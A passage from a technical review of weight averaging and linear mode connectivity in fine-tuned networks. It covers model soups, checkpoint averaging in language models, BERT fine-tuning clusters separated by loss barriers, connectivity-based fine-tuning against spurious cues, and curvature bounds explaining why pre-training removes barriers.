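For example, suppose the loss at the midpoint is 0.1 below the mean of the two ends and follows a parabola in between. The curvature term then contributes −0.1. Suppose also that there are two classes, that the difference in logits between the two end models is 2 larger for one class than for the other, and that β = 1. If the soup gives one class a probability of 0.9, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 2² = 0.36, which contributes 0.36/8 = 0.045. The soup's loss is then 0.055 lower than the ensemble's. If the soup gives each class a probability of 0.5, the variance is 1 and contributes 0.125, so the ensemble's loss is 0.025 lower.

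The derivation starts from the exact result that the logits of the soup and the ensemble differ only because the logits curve along the line between the two networks' weights. Wortsman and colleagues then assume that this curvature is constant, that the resulting difference in logits is small, and that the logits change at a nearly steady rate from A to B. All three assumptions become doubtful if the networks' weights are far apart.

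They tested the formula on 21 pairs of networks at 11 points on each line. When they left out networks trained at the highest learning rate, 10⁻⁴, the predictions correlated strongly with the true differences and mostly had the right sign. They do not expect the formula to be accurate at 10⁻⁴, because those networks end up far from the checkpoint.

Weight averaging also fails at high learning rates. In the Model soups experiments, error rose along the line between a network fine-tuned at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and one fine-tuned at ten times that rate. Both had started from the same checkpoint, so a shared checkpoint does not guarantee linear connectivity. Ensembles of networks fine-tuned at high rates did better than soups of them, since an ensemble does not need a low-loss path. But these networks were also less accurate individually, and both ensembles and soups did better at moderate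 rates. The greedy recipe usually leaves such networks out, so the failure does little harm in practice.

### Text classification and other limits

The gains were smaller and less consistent on text. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned two BERT and three T5 models on four classification tasks, with 32 runs for each combination of model and task. The greedy soup beat the best single network in 10 of the 20 combinations and tied with it in the rest. Some of these gains are tiny. The validation set for RTE, a sentence-pair task similar to MNLI, has only 277 examples, so one T5 model's rise from 78.3% to 79.1% amounts to two more correct answers. The largest gain on RTE, from 82.7% to 84.8%, amounts to six.

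Uniform soups never beat the best network on text, and some failed completely. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, the best BERT-base network scored 59.1 and the uniform soup scored 0.0, which is no better than chance. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that the wide range of training settings may be the cause. Learning rates went up to 10⁻³, ten times the highest rate in the main image experiment, so there were probably loss barriers between some of the networks.

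The gain from a soup also depends on the pre-training data. Soups of vision transformers pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet gained less than soups of CLIP models, whose pre-training data was bigger and more varied. Soups may also fail to improve calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. An ensemble of 20 CLIP networks that differed only in their random seeds was better calibrated than its members, but a soup of the same networks was not.

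### Soups of separate runs in language models

Developers of large language models now average weights at several stages of training, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes one of the clearest gains. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, follows general pre-training with mid-training, a shorter stage on selected text such as mathematics and code. For the 32-billion-weight model, it ran mid-training twice from the same checkpoint with different random seeds and averaged the weights of the two resulting models. The table gives the paper's scores on four groups of tests.

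| Network | Mathematics | Code | Science, multiple choice | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 66.8 | 38.4 | 74.6 | 75.9 |
| Run 2 | 65.4 | 39.3 | 74.8 | 76.3 |
| Average of the two | 69.7 | 39.7 | 75.6 | 76.9 |

The average is better than both runs in every column, with the largest gain in mathematics. The team found no similar gain in early experiments on the 7-billion-weight model, so it released the result of a single run. Averaging also helped the larger model more in OLMo 2, the team's previous generation. In mathematics, a soup of four 32-billion-weight runs scored 53.9 against 51.9 for the best run, while a soup of three 7-billion-weight runs scored 41.7 against 41.4.

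A second run doubles the compute for this stage, so a fair comparison is with one longer run. Huang and colleagues, from Ant Group's Ling team, made this comparison during mid-training of a model with 7.9 billion weights. They started several runs from one checkpoint and varied the data order, learning rate and other settings. They used only runs whose training loss stayed within 1% of the baseline's. The scores are averages over a large set of tests.

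| What they averaged | Same total training | Each run at full length |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from one run | 68.55 | 68.55 |
| Final checkpoint of each run | 68.43 | 68.67 |
| Best few checkpoints of each run | 68.72 | 68.96 |

With the same total training budget, averaging several shorter runs scored 0.17 points higher than a single run when the average used the best checkpoints of each run, and 0.12 points lower when it used only the final ones. With full-length runs, the gain was 0.41 points. Every figure is the best of several configurations, so chance may account for part of these small differences. The advantage persisted after identical fine-tuning, where the full-length version scored 61.52 and the single run 61.11. The best score rose from 68.79 with two runs to 69.08 with five, and each added run helped less than the one before, as the formula with a shared error predicts.

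Averaging networks trained with different seeds does not always improve on the individual networks. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) tested all 11 possible soups of four encoders that differed only in their seeds and make each decision in one pass. No soup was measurably more accurate than its members, although the test had only 743 items, too few to detect a difference of one point. The networks disagreed with each other on 9.5% of decisions, while a soup of two differed from each of its members on only 5.2%, so the soup was a compromise between networks of equal quality.

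Training each network to its best accuracy may also be the wrong goal if the networks will be merged. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that overtrained CLIP and T5 networks merge less well because merging loses the difficult examples they had memorised.

### Averages within one run and one model family

*Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) argues that soups work best with many different networks, which makes them impractical at large scale. Many teams instead average checkpoints from a single run, which takes less compute. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six checkpoints of pre-training, about 1.6 billion tokens apart, and weighting the later ones more heavily. The result was consistently better than any of the six. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes averaging three checkpoints of a Polish model from different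 phases of preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers. Equal weighting gave the best results of all the merging methods tried. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports only small gains from checkpoint averaging, and its developers released an unaveraged checkpoint.

Averaging model versions requires some care with how the files store the weights. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) averaged two earlier models of the same lineage to make a 35-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model. Because the two files could store the same expert weights in different layouts, the developers first converted both to a common layout. They then used cosine similarity to check that the corresponding experts matched, and would have abandoned the merge if the match had been weak.

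Soups of language models that do not share a checkpoint still fail. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that averages of separately pre-trained models score close to random on standard tests.

*Souper-Model* (Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2025) averages tool-calling models that different developers fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights. The scores are accuracies on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models call software tools.

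| Network | 70 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 78.56 | 72.37 |
| Uniform soup of all the models | 68.33 | 69.80 |
| Uniform soup of selected models | 78.40 | 74.01 |
| Weighted soup of selected models | 80.68 | 76.50 |

The uniform soup lost ten points at the larger size, where one of the four models scored only 54.49. Maiti and colleagues selected models that were strong in different categories of the test and then searched for the best share of each. Both steps use leaderboard scores, so the gain on new tool-calling tasks could be smaller. The weighted soup of 8-billion-weight models also scored 38.9 on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge, while the best model in it scored 34.2, so at least some of the benefit extends beyond the test used to build the soup. Models merged with more complex methods, which delete most of each model's changes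 before combining them, scored below 10 on MMLU-Pro.

### Reasoning and reward-trained models

Some developers release one version of a model that answers directly and another that first writes out a long chain of reasoning. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) interpolated between such versions in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* and measured average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems. One pair was two versions of Qwen3-4B, and the other was Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a reasoning model from DeepSeek.

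| Share of the reasoning model (a) | Qwen3-4B pair | Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4 | 34.6 |
| 0.3 | 81.0 | 52.0 |
| 0.5 | 85.3 | 57.6 |
| 0.7 | 89.9 | 66.2 |
| 1 | 88.2 | 67.3 |

At a = 0.7, the interpolated Qwen3 model was more accurate than both originals and used about 27% fewer tokens than the reasoning model. In the other pair, the reasoning model was the most accurate. Neither interpolation path has a noticeable barrier, since accuracy stays close to or above a linear interpolation between the two original models' accuracies. Yang and colleagues also cite a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the two Qwen3 models' weights in every layer as proof of linear connectivity. This similarity is weaker evidence than the accuracies, because two fine-tuned models can have mostly the same weights and still have a barrier between them.

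Averaging the weights of a reasoning model trained on examples with those of one trained on rewards mostly gives a compromise between the two. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* (2025) tried this with models that reason about images. As the share of the example-trained model grew, accuracy rose on one of five tests and fell on the other four. The soup with the best average accuracy had a one-quarter share of the example-trained model.

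Rewards for different skills can also interfere when developers train on all of them together. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), joint training made a company's language model worse at following instructions. The developers instead trained three copies of one fine-tuned checkpoint, each with rewards for a different skill, and merged them. They used spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between two sets of weights, and chose the proportions by trial on validation data. They have no general rule for setting them in another model.

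Models trained with rewards may be easier to merge than models trained on examples. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) merged models that specialise in mathematics, code and following instructions with TIES, a method that removes small weight changes and resolves conflicts between the rest. Instruction-following scores fell by 28.7% for models trained on examples, but only 0.3% to 2.6% for models trained with three reward-based algorithms. The difference also appeared with other base models of 3, 8 and 24 billion weights. Because TIES alters the weight changes before combining them, these results do not measure the loss barrier on a straight line.

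## Fine-tuned models that are not linearly connected

In experiments on a handful of image tasks, Neyshabur and colleagues found no barrier between pairs of fine-tuned ResNet-50 classifiers. Later papers often state the result much more broadly. Yang and colleagues, who interpolated between fast and slow reasoning models, present it in an appendix as a theorem, though Neyshabur and colleagues did not prove one. According to the theorem, two models fine-tuned from one checkpoint stay in the checkpoint's basin, even if their tasks or training settings differ. A corollary adds that all such models are linearly connected.

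The corollary's proof also has a gap. It treats a basin as a connected region of low loss, but a straight line between two points in a connected region can leave it, for example if the region is shaped like a horseshoe. Yang and colleagues fill the gap by assuming that the basin is roughly convex near the models, which is almost what they want to prove. The general claim is false, since Wortsman and colleagues found a barrier at a high learning rate.

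Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026) repeat the overstatement in *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, writing that earlier studies established that models with the same initialisation share a basin. Yet one of the studies they cite, by Frankle and colleagues, found large barriers between most networks that shared only their random starting weights. Baumann and colleagues take the more careful view that a long shared training history makes interpolation more plausible but does not guarantee that any two fine-tuned checkpoints can be merged.

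### Many runs of one language model

The most detailed counterexample comes from Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They compared many networks fine-tuned from the same BERT checkpoint on three tasks:

- **MNLI** (100 runs): does one sentence follow from another?
- **QQP** (100 runs): do two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing?
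- **CoLA** (48 runs): is a sentence grammatical?

Within each task, the runs used the same training examples and settings but differed in data order. For MNLI and QQP, they also differed in the random starting weights of the classifier, the final layer that turns BERT's output into an answer.

The MNLI networks came from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). The 100 networks were about equally accurate on MNLI but differed widely in accuracy on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "The nurse thanked the pilot" implies "The pilot was thanked by the nurse" but not "The nurse was thanked by the pilot". A network that relies only on shared words gives the same answer to both.

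Juneja and colleagues took the five networks with the best scores on this kind of HANS example and the five with the worst. They measured the loss on ordinary MNLI examples along the lines between them. Pairs from the same group were well connected, but there was a barrier between high scorers and low scorers.

### Measuring the barriers and finding the clusters

The standard loss barrier can miss a hump in the loss. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on the line between two models is 1.0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.4 and 1.0. The barrier is 0 because the loss never rises above its value at the ends, even though the middle point is 0.3 higher than the points on either side. Juneja and colleagues instead used the convexity gap, the largest barrier on any stretch of the line, which is 0.3 here. They estimated it from points one tenth of the line apart, using 512 examples.

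They computed the gap for every pair of networks and grouped the networks with spectral clustering, which puts items in the same group if the distances between them are small. The table gives each cluster's average score. QQP and PAWS-QQP scores are F1, which combines the share of predicted matches that are correct with the share of true matches found. CoLA scores are correlations between predictions and correct answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

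| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 0.844 | 0.839 |
| HANS, word overlap, accuracy | 0.301 | 0.096 |
| QQP | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| PAWS-QQP, reordered questions | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, sentences from other sources | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The MNLI split is the clearest. The best of the 12 networks in the smaller cluster scored only about 16% on the HANS word-overlap examples, and the larger cluster averaged 30%. The correct answer to all of these examples is "does not follow", and guessing at random would score 50%. Both clusters rely on word overlap, the smaller one almost completely.

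Networks in the larger cluster are more sensitive to sentence structure, which leads to a shortcut of their own: they tend to treat any complete phrase or clause inside a sentence as implied by it. For example, "If the nurse left, the pilot stayed" does not imply "the nurse left". Networks that did well on such examples tended to be in the smaller cluster, probably because they ignored structure altogether.

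The evidence from the other two tasks is weaker. The QQP clusters differ by only 0.012 on reordered questions, and ordinary QQP scores separate them more cleanly than the challenge set, PAWS-QQP, does. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that PAWS-QQP may not capture the real difference. On CoLA, the smaller cluster is a single network, which accounted for all the substantial gaps. They also chose the CoLA training script because it produced more pronounced barriers.

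### How separate the clusters are

A network's position relative to the two clusters predicted its HANS score better than the sharpness of the loss around it did. The magnitude of the correlation was about 0.65 with 256 examples and higher with 512, but only 0.49 when the standard barrier replaced the convexity gap. Gaps computed from the training loss also predicted HANS scores, so a developer could look for such clusters without a challenge set.

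More fine-tuning does not merge the clusters. Juneja and colleagues compared the QQP networks at three stages of training. Some networks near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, but networks well inside either cluster moved further into their own.

The boundary is gradual, however. Members of the larger MNLI cluster near the boundary behave a little more like the smaller cluster. Clustering the networks by the distance between their weights also produced clear clusters that predicted HANS scores, so the barriers may partly reflect how far apart the networks are. Juneja and colleagues argue that distance does not fully explain the barriers, because the barrier grows with distance differently within a cluster and between clusters. They also found that on a plane through three networks from the same cluster, the loss had a small hump in the middle of the triangle, so low loss between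 every pair does not guarantee that the average of three networks is good.

Neuron matching did not lower the barriers. Juneja and colleagues applied the matching methods of Ainsworth and colleagues within each attention head and found no order better than the original. Shuffled neurons are therefore an unlikely cause of the barriers, though the search may have missed a better order.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) used CKA and stitching to find that the two MNLI groups differ mainly in BERT's later layers. Stitching feeds the output of one network's early layers into another's later layers. The paper also treats the split by HANS score and the split by connectivity as essentially the same. This is too strong, since Juneja and colleagues claim only that the clusters explain some of the unusually low scores.

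### RoBERTa and longer pre-training

Juneja and colleagues repeated the MNLI experiment with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pre-trained for longer, with a slightly different objective and settings. The RoBERTa networks scored much better on the word-overlap examples and showed no clear clusters. They were still not linearly connected. The barriers between them were similar in size to those between BERT networks, but did not divide the networks into two groups.

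Juneja and colleagues suggest longer pre-training as the reason, but the comparison can't separate its effect from those of the other changes. Later tests of pre-training length give mixed results. In the RoBERTa experiment of Qin and colleagues, the accuracy drop between MNLI networks disappeared after about 5% of the computation used to pre-train BERT. If the amount of pre-training alone determined whether fine-tuned networks are linearly connected, BERT should have had enough long before the end of its pre-training.

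But their experiment could easily have missed a split like BERT's. If 12 of 100 networks are in a separate cluster, two networks chosen at random come from different clusters only 21% of the time. Qin and colleagues ran each experiment three times, and about half the time, none of three random pairs would include networks from both clusters. For CoLA, where one of the 48 networks stood apart, only 4% of pairs include it.

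In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, however, the longest-trained of three BERT checkpoints gave the largest barriers on two tasks. Longer pre-training may reduce some kinds of split, but it does not reliably lower the barrier.

Juneja and colleagues also tried training only the classifier first, with the rest of BERT frozen, and then fine-tuning the whole network. This greatly reduced the convexity gaps, and the clusters nearly disappeared. Training the classifier alone is a convex problem, so different runs reach similar classifiers before the rest of BERT starts to change. The random classifier at the start of ordinary fine-tuning may therefore help make runs diverge. It cannot be the only cause of the divergence, because the CoLA runs differed only in data order.

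Juneja and colleagues offer two reasons why image classifiers might behave differently from text classifiers. Image classifiers may rely mostly on local textures and curves, while grammar depends on the structure of a whole sentence. Image classifiers may also settle into a basin early, while training is still close to a convex problem. Their experiments don't directly support either explanation. They also suggest that averages of text classifiers from different clusters could fall on a barrier. Along with the very high learning rates, this would help explain why soups gained less on text.

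### A test across languages in larger models

Lee and colleagues recently fine-tuned three larger language models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights), Qwen3 (8 billion) and Gemma 2 (9 billion), with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. For each model, they trained a separate adapter for English and for each of several other languages, using 5,000 examples per language. They then tested networks on the line between the English adapter and each of the others, using questions in the other language.

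For sentence inference and reading comprehension, performance was mostly flat along the line. For mathematics, Lee and colleagues first excluded every case in which fine-tuning in the target language made the model worse. That removed 23 of the 27 combinations of model and language, including all of Gemma's. Of the remaining four, Llama in Bengali and Qwen in Thai had a barrier. For Qwen in Bengali and Swahili, accuracy rose steadily from the English adapter to the target-language one.

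Lee and colleagues describe all four pairs as disconnected, because their criterion also requires the English adapter to match the other one. But they also use the formula of Entezari and colleagues, under which a steady rise is not a barrier. Their conclusion that connectivity depends on the task therefore rests on two pairs.

They also continued to train the English adapter on 500 mathematics examples in the target language, updating only one third of the layers at a time. Updating the early or the middle layers was enough to connect most pairs, while updating the final layers helped little. Because this extra training used data from the other adapter's task and language, it is not surprising that the two networks became easier to connect.

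### Networks that rely on a misleading cue

The BERT clusters suggest that barriers separate networks that solve a task in different ways. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) formally defined this difference in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They assume that each example comes from independent factors, such as an object's shape and its background. A network is invariant to a factor if setting that factor to random values does not increase its loss. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same factors. A network that recognises birds by shape is therefore dissimilar to one that recognises them by blue sky, even if both are always right on the training images.

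The definition is based on the networks' behaviour and depends on which factors the researchers choose to vary. Two networks that both rely on shape are considered similar even if their internal computations are quite different.

Lubana and colleagues added cues to images to create factors they could control. In their CIFAR-10 set, a 3 × 3 pixel box appeared in a position that depended on the class. The box is easier to learn than the object, so networks trained on these images relied on the box. The team then tested networks on images with no box, with the correct box, with a box in a random position, and with the correct box on a random image.

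They first compared networks trained with and without cues. A trained curved path connected them, but the straight line had a barrier even after activation matching. This result alone is weak evidence that the cues caused the barrier. The networks were ResNet-18 and VGG-13, and matching often leaves a barrier between standard-width networks of these kinds even when they are trained on identical data.

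The fine-tuning experiments are better evidence because the two networks they compare share the same pre-training. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on images with box cues, then fine-tuned them on images without the cues. At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually remained linearly connected to the original and still relied on the cue. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the cue. If the cue had been perfectly reliable in pre-training, there was a barrier at every learning rate, because the original network had learned nothing useful about the objects themselves.

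### Leaving the region on purpose

Lubana and colleagues used these results to design connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT). It needs a small set of clean images and minimises the sum of three terms:

1. The cross-entropy on the clean images.
2. A barrier term, |1 − L|, where L is the loss on images with cues at a random point near the middle of the line back to the original network. This pushes the loss there towards 1.
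3. An invariance term, which is the squared distance between each class's average activations on clean images and on images with cues, averaged over the classes. The activations come from the last hidden layer.

The barrier term drives the network away from the original solution, and the invariance term favours solutions that ignore the cue. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. The box appeared in 60% of the pre-training images, and fine-tuning used 2,500 clean images.

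| Method | No box | Correct box | Random box | Correct box, random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Retraining the last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| CBFT | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

A network that ignores the box should score about the same in the first three columns and about 10% in the last. CBFT comes close to this pattern. The ordinarily fine-tuned networks do equally well on clean images, so a developer who tested only on clean images would not notice that they still follow the box.

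CBFT was less successful on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy was 42.7% without the cue and 65.0% with it. On CIFAR-100, removing the barrier term raised accuracy on random images with the correct cue from 14.6% to 81.6%, so the network was relying on the cue again. Removing the invariance term sometimes made a network use the cue backwards, so that the correct cue lowered its accuracy. In a dataset that joined each photograph to a matching picture of clothing, one such network scored 74.2% on photographs alone and 40.4% with the clothing picture included.

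### From "connected" to "works the same way"

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two networks are not linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries such as neuron order, they must be mechanistically dissimilar. This does not imply that two connected networks work in the same way, and a small example shows that they may not.

Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data, and the task is to output their shared value. Network A has weights (1, 0) and uses only x₁. Network B has weights (0, 1) and uses only x₂. Every network on the line between them computes (1 − a)x₁ + ax₂, which equals the shared value, so there is no barrier. If x₂ becomes random, A is still correct but B fails. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that connected networks can differ in this way, and give linear models as the example.

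Lubana and colleagues also give a proof that they present as support for the conjecture, but it supports a limited form of the converse. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, equal and fixed output weights, and zero loss. The output is an average of ReLUs, and each ReLU can only bend upwards along a straight line in weight space. If the output stays constant along the line between two networks, none of the ReLUs can bend, so each neuron must be active on the same examples in both networks. They argue that this is impossible, however the neurons are ordered, if one network relies on a simple feature and the other on a more complex one, so such networks cannot be linearly connected. They also argue that networks relying on different features of equal complexity should be rare, because training would usually find both features.

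The evidence for the conjecture is experimental. In the cue experiments, fine-tuned networks separated by a barrier also behaved differently, and moving a network across a barrier changed which cues it relied on. The BERT clusters on MNLI fit this pattern. Other results are harder to reconcile with the conjecture. Zhao and colleagues rescaled weights to construct networks that compute the same function but can have an arbitrarily high barrier between them, although Lubana and colleagues exclude such cases because ordinary training rarely reaches them. The RoBERTa networks had barriers but no clear split on HANS. They may differ in some way that HANS does not test, but the same could be said of any test that finds no difference, which makes the conjecture difficult to refute.

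Linearly connected networks are not necessarily interchangeable. Within the larger BERT cluster on MNLI, accuracy on the word-overlap examples had a standard deviation of 11 points around an average of 30%, so two networks from that cluster could easily score 19% and 41%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise cautions that the absence of a loss barrier does not guarantee that two networks have the same mechanisms.

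## Why pre-training removes the barrier

Researchers have offered several explanations for why fine-tuned networks can be averaged. An explanation has to cover both the usual case, where there is no barrier, and exceptions such as the BERT clusters. Fine-tuned copies may keep the neuron roles they inherit, move too little to reach a barrier, or start after pre-training has already determined which basin they end in. They may also reuse the same general features in a flat region of the loss. Finally, the activations of an averaged network may be the average of the original networks' activations, though this describes successful averaging more than it explains it.

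### Inherited neuron roles

Two copies of a checkpoint start with the same trained neurons in the same order. If fine-tuning adjusts the neurons without changing their functions, averaging the two networks combines the weights of neurons that have the same function.

The theory of fixed weights by Bürgin and colleagues suggests why neurons should keep their roles during fine-tuning. In their networks, each neuron's weights are the sum of a fixed part, which both networks share, and a trained part. In fine-tuned networks, the pre-trained weights are the shared part and the change during fine-tuning is the trained part. Suppose two neurons have pre-trained weight vectors of length 1 at right angles, so that they are √2, or about 1.4, apart. If fine-tuning moves each neuron by 0.1, they would have to move 14 times as far to swap roles.

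The analogy is imperfect. In Bürgin and colleagues' networks, weight decay acts on the trained part, which pulls each neuron towards its fixed part. Ordinary weight decay during fine-tuning pulls the weights towards zero rather than the checkpoint, so neurons keep their roles only if fine-tuning is gentle enough not to disturb them.

Copies that share only random starting weights also begin with their neurons in the same order, yet ResNets and VGGs trained this way have large barriers. The explanation can still hold because a random neuron has no role to preserve, but it requires the shared neurons to be trained already. It is harder to reconcile with Kwok and colleagues' finding that weight matching did not lower the barrier between copies that had diverged from the same random weights. If the copies had merely exchanged neuron roles, matching should have lowered it.

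The BERT clusters show that inheriting neuron roles from pre-training is not enough to remove the barrier. Juneja and colleagues found no neuron order better than the original, so the neurons had probably kept their places, but the barrier between the clusters remained. The best evidence that inherited roles matter is that networks pre-trained separately, such as Qin and colleagues' two RoBERTa models, perform badly when averaged after fine-tuning.

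### A barrier needs distance and downward curvature

Another explanation is that fine-tuned networks stay close together. A short argument about any two networks A and B shows how much this helps.

Let g(a) be the loss at the point (1 − a)A + aB, and let D be the distance between the networks. Suppose that the second derivative of the loss, per unit of distance along the line, never falls below −κ. Since a covers the whole distance D as it goes from 0 to 1, g″(a) ≥ −κD². Now define

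h(a) = g(a) − [(1 − a)g(0) + a g(1)] − ½κD²a(1 − a)

The ramp in square brackets is straight, so its second derivative is 0. The last term contributes +κD², so h″(a) = g″(a) + κD² ≥ 0 and h is convex. It is also 0 at both ends, and a convex function never rises above the line joining its ends, so h(a) ≤ 0 everywhere. Therefore

barrier ≤ max over a of ½a(1 − a)κD² = ⅛κD²

Entezari and colleagues measure the barrier as the greatest height of the loss along the path above a linear interpolation between the two networks' losses. This barrier is at most one eighth of the largest downward curvature along the path times the squared distance between the networks' weights, so it is zero if either factor is zero. The bound holds even when the networks are far apart, but it assumes a smooth loss. A ReLU network's loss is only approximately smooth, after averaging over many examples.

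We can check the bound on the toy function (θ + 1)²(θ − 1)² from the discussion of ridges. Its minima are 2 apart, and its second derivative is lowest at θ = 0, where it equals −4. The bound is therefore ⅛ × 4 × 2² = 2, while the actual barrier is 1 and Singh and colleagues' estimate is 4.

Downward curvature has only one possible source. The usual losses are convex functions ℓ of the network's outputs f, and differentiating twice along the line gives, for each example,

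g″ = (f′)ᵀ ℓ″ f′ + ℓ′ · f″

The first term is never negative, because ℓ is convex. The second can be negative only if f″ is not zero, meaning the outputs change at a varying rate as the weights move in a straight line. If the outputs change at a constant rate along the line, there is no barrier, however far apart its endpoints are.

### Applying the bound to the measured distances

We can put the distances that Neyshabur and colleagues measured between pairs of ResNet-50s into this bound. For the last column of the table, we assume that κ is the same for both kinds of pair and that the bound is 1 for the pair trained from random weights.

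| Task | Squared distance, random weights ÷ fine-tuned | Bound for the fine-tuned pair |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 17.8 | 0.06 |
| Clipart | 21.3 | 0.05 |
| Quickdraw | 12.6 | 0.08 |
| CheXpert | 1.6 | 0.61 |

On the three DomainNet tasks, the shorter distance between fine-tuned networks could by itself shrink the barrier to almost nothing. On CheXpert, it could remove only about 40% of the barrier, yet the barrier between fine-tuned networks disappeared there too. The loss must therefore curve downward less between the fine-tuned CheXpert networks than between those trained from random weights.

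The distances that the networks moved from their starting points are also evidence against small movement as a full explanation. Neyshabur and colleagues report these distances on a different scale, so they can only be compared within a task. On clipart, the networks trained from random weights moved about four times as far as the fine-tuned ones (23,249 against 5,668), but on CheXpert the fine-tuned networks moved further (4,984 against 4,174).

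The learning rate is a possible confounder, because a smaller one usually moves the weights less. Pre-trained networks generally did better with the smaller of two learning rates, and randomly initialised networks did better with the larger. On CheXpert, fine-tuning at a rate of 0.1 failed to converge. Neyshabur and colleagues trained the randomly initialised X-ray networks at both 0.1 and 0.02 and found barriers at both rates, so the smaller rate did not remove the barrier without pre-training.

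Large learning rates can bring the barrier back after pre-training, as both Wortsman and colleagues and Lubana and colleagues found. This fits the bound, because a higher rate usually moves the networks further apart and into regions where their outputs curve more. In the language models that Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned, however, distance hardly predicted the barriers.

Rescaling a ReLU neuron's input and output weights changes both D and κ without changing the function, so comparing distances between networks with differently scaled weights can mislead, even though the bound still holds.

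### Fine-tuning in the nearly linear regime

If a network's outputs were an exactly linear function of its weights, the loss would be convex and no two fine-tuned networks could have a barrier between them. A common approximation replaces the network near its pre-trained weights θ₀ with its tangent:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, work out when this approximation is good. They add a penalty, ½λ‖θ − θ₀‖², which pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint. With the squared loss, they prove that after training time t

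‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ 2GE₀ × (1 − e^(−λt))/λ

E₀ is the size of the checkpoint's errors on the new task, and G is an upper limit on how fast the outputs can change with the weights. The proof bounds the push from the gradient by 2GE₀ and uses the pull to gradually reduce earlier movement. The pull is applied only when it does not work against the gradient, to keep the loss from rising.

With λ = 0.1, the last factor is 6.3 after 10 units of time and never exceeds 10. Without the pull, it equals t, so it reaches 100 after 100 units. The bound also implies that a pre-trained checkpoint that is already nearly right on the new task moves little, because its E₀ is small.

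Two networks that each stay within a distance R of the checkpoint are at most 2R apart, so by the curvature bound the barrier between them is at most ⅛κ(2R)² = ½κR². The pull keeps R below 2GE₀/λ, so doubling λ cuts this limit on the barrier to a quarter, provided κ stays the same. But too strong a pull makes the fine-tuned network worse at its task, as Rahimi Afzal and colleagues found with λ = 50.

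Ordinary fine-tuning has no such pull, and it is not always nearly linear. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues cite a finding by Malladi and colleagues that language models fine-tuned with meaningful prompts behaved almost linearly under some conditions but not others. In their paper on cross-task linearity, Zhou and colleagues discuss a stronger objection by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, who replaced fine-tuned models with their tangent approximations at the checkpoint. The approximations performed worse than the real models, both on single tasks and when several fine-tuning updates were added together.

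A network can fail this test and still be easy to average, because averaging tolerates more curvature. Suppose the second derivative of the outputs along any straight line in weight space is at most c in magnitude. At a distance r from the checkpoint, the tangent's error is at most ½cr². For two networks a distance D apart, the output at their midpoint differs from the average of their outputs by at most ⅛cD². For the networks fine-tuned on real photographs, r was about 165 and D about 193, so the bound for averaging is 2.9 times smaller. For CheXpert, r was about 237 and D about 200, so it is 5.6 times smaller. The tangent also has to extrapolate from the checkpoint, while averaging depends only on the region between two trained networks.

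### Activations that average

If the midpoint network's outputs equal the average of the two networks' outputs, a convex loss guarantees that there is no barrier at the midpoint. Bürgin and colleagues prove that when the outputs deviate from that average, the loss rises above the straight line between the two networks' losses by at most the root-mean-square deviation times the steepest slope of the loss. For cross-entropy, the steepest slope with respect to the logits is √2, so a root-mean-square deviation of 0.1 can add at most about 0.14 to the loss.

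The deviation can stay small because each layer's error term is a quarter of the product of the weight difference and the activation difference. If both differences shrink to a quarter of their size, the error term shrinks to a sixteenth. In their paper on layerwise linear feature connectivity, Zhou and colleagues point out that weight matching tries to reduce the weight difference and activation matching tries to reduce the activation difference. Fine-tuned copies of the same pre-trained network start with both differences at zero.

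In the pairs they measured, however, the product of the weight and activation differences was negligible even though neither difference was small. They did not test fine-tuned networks, so it is unclear whether fine-tuned pairs avoid the barrier because these differences are small or because the weight differences barely act on the activation differences.

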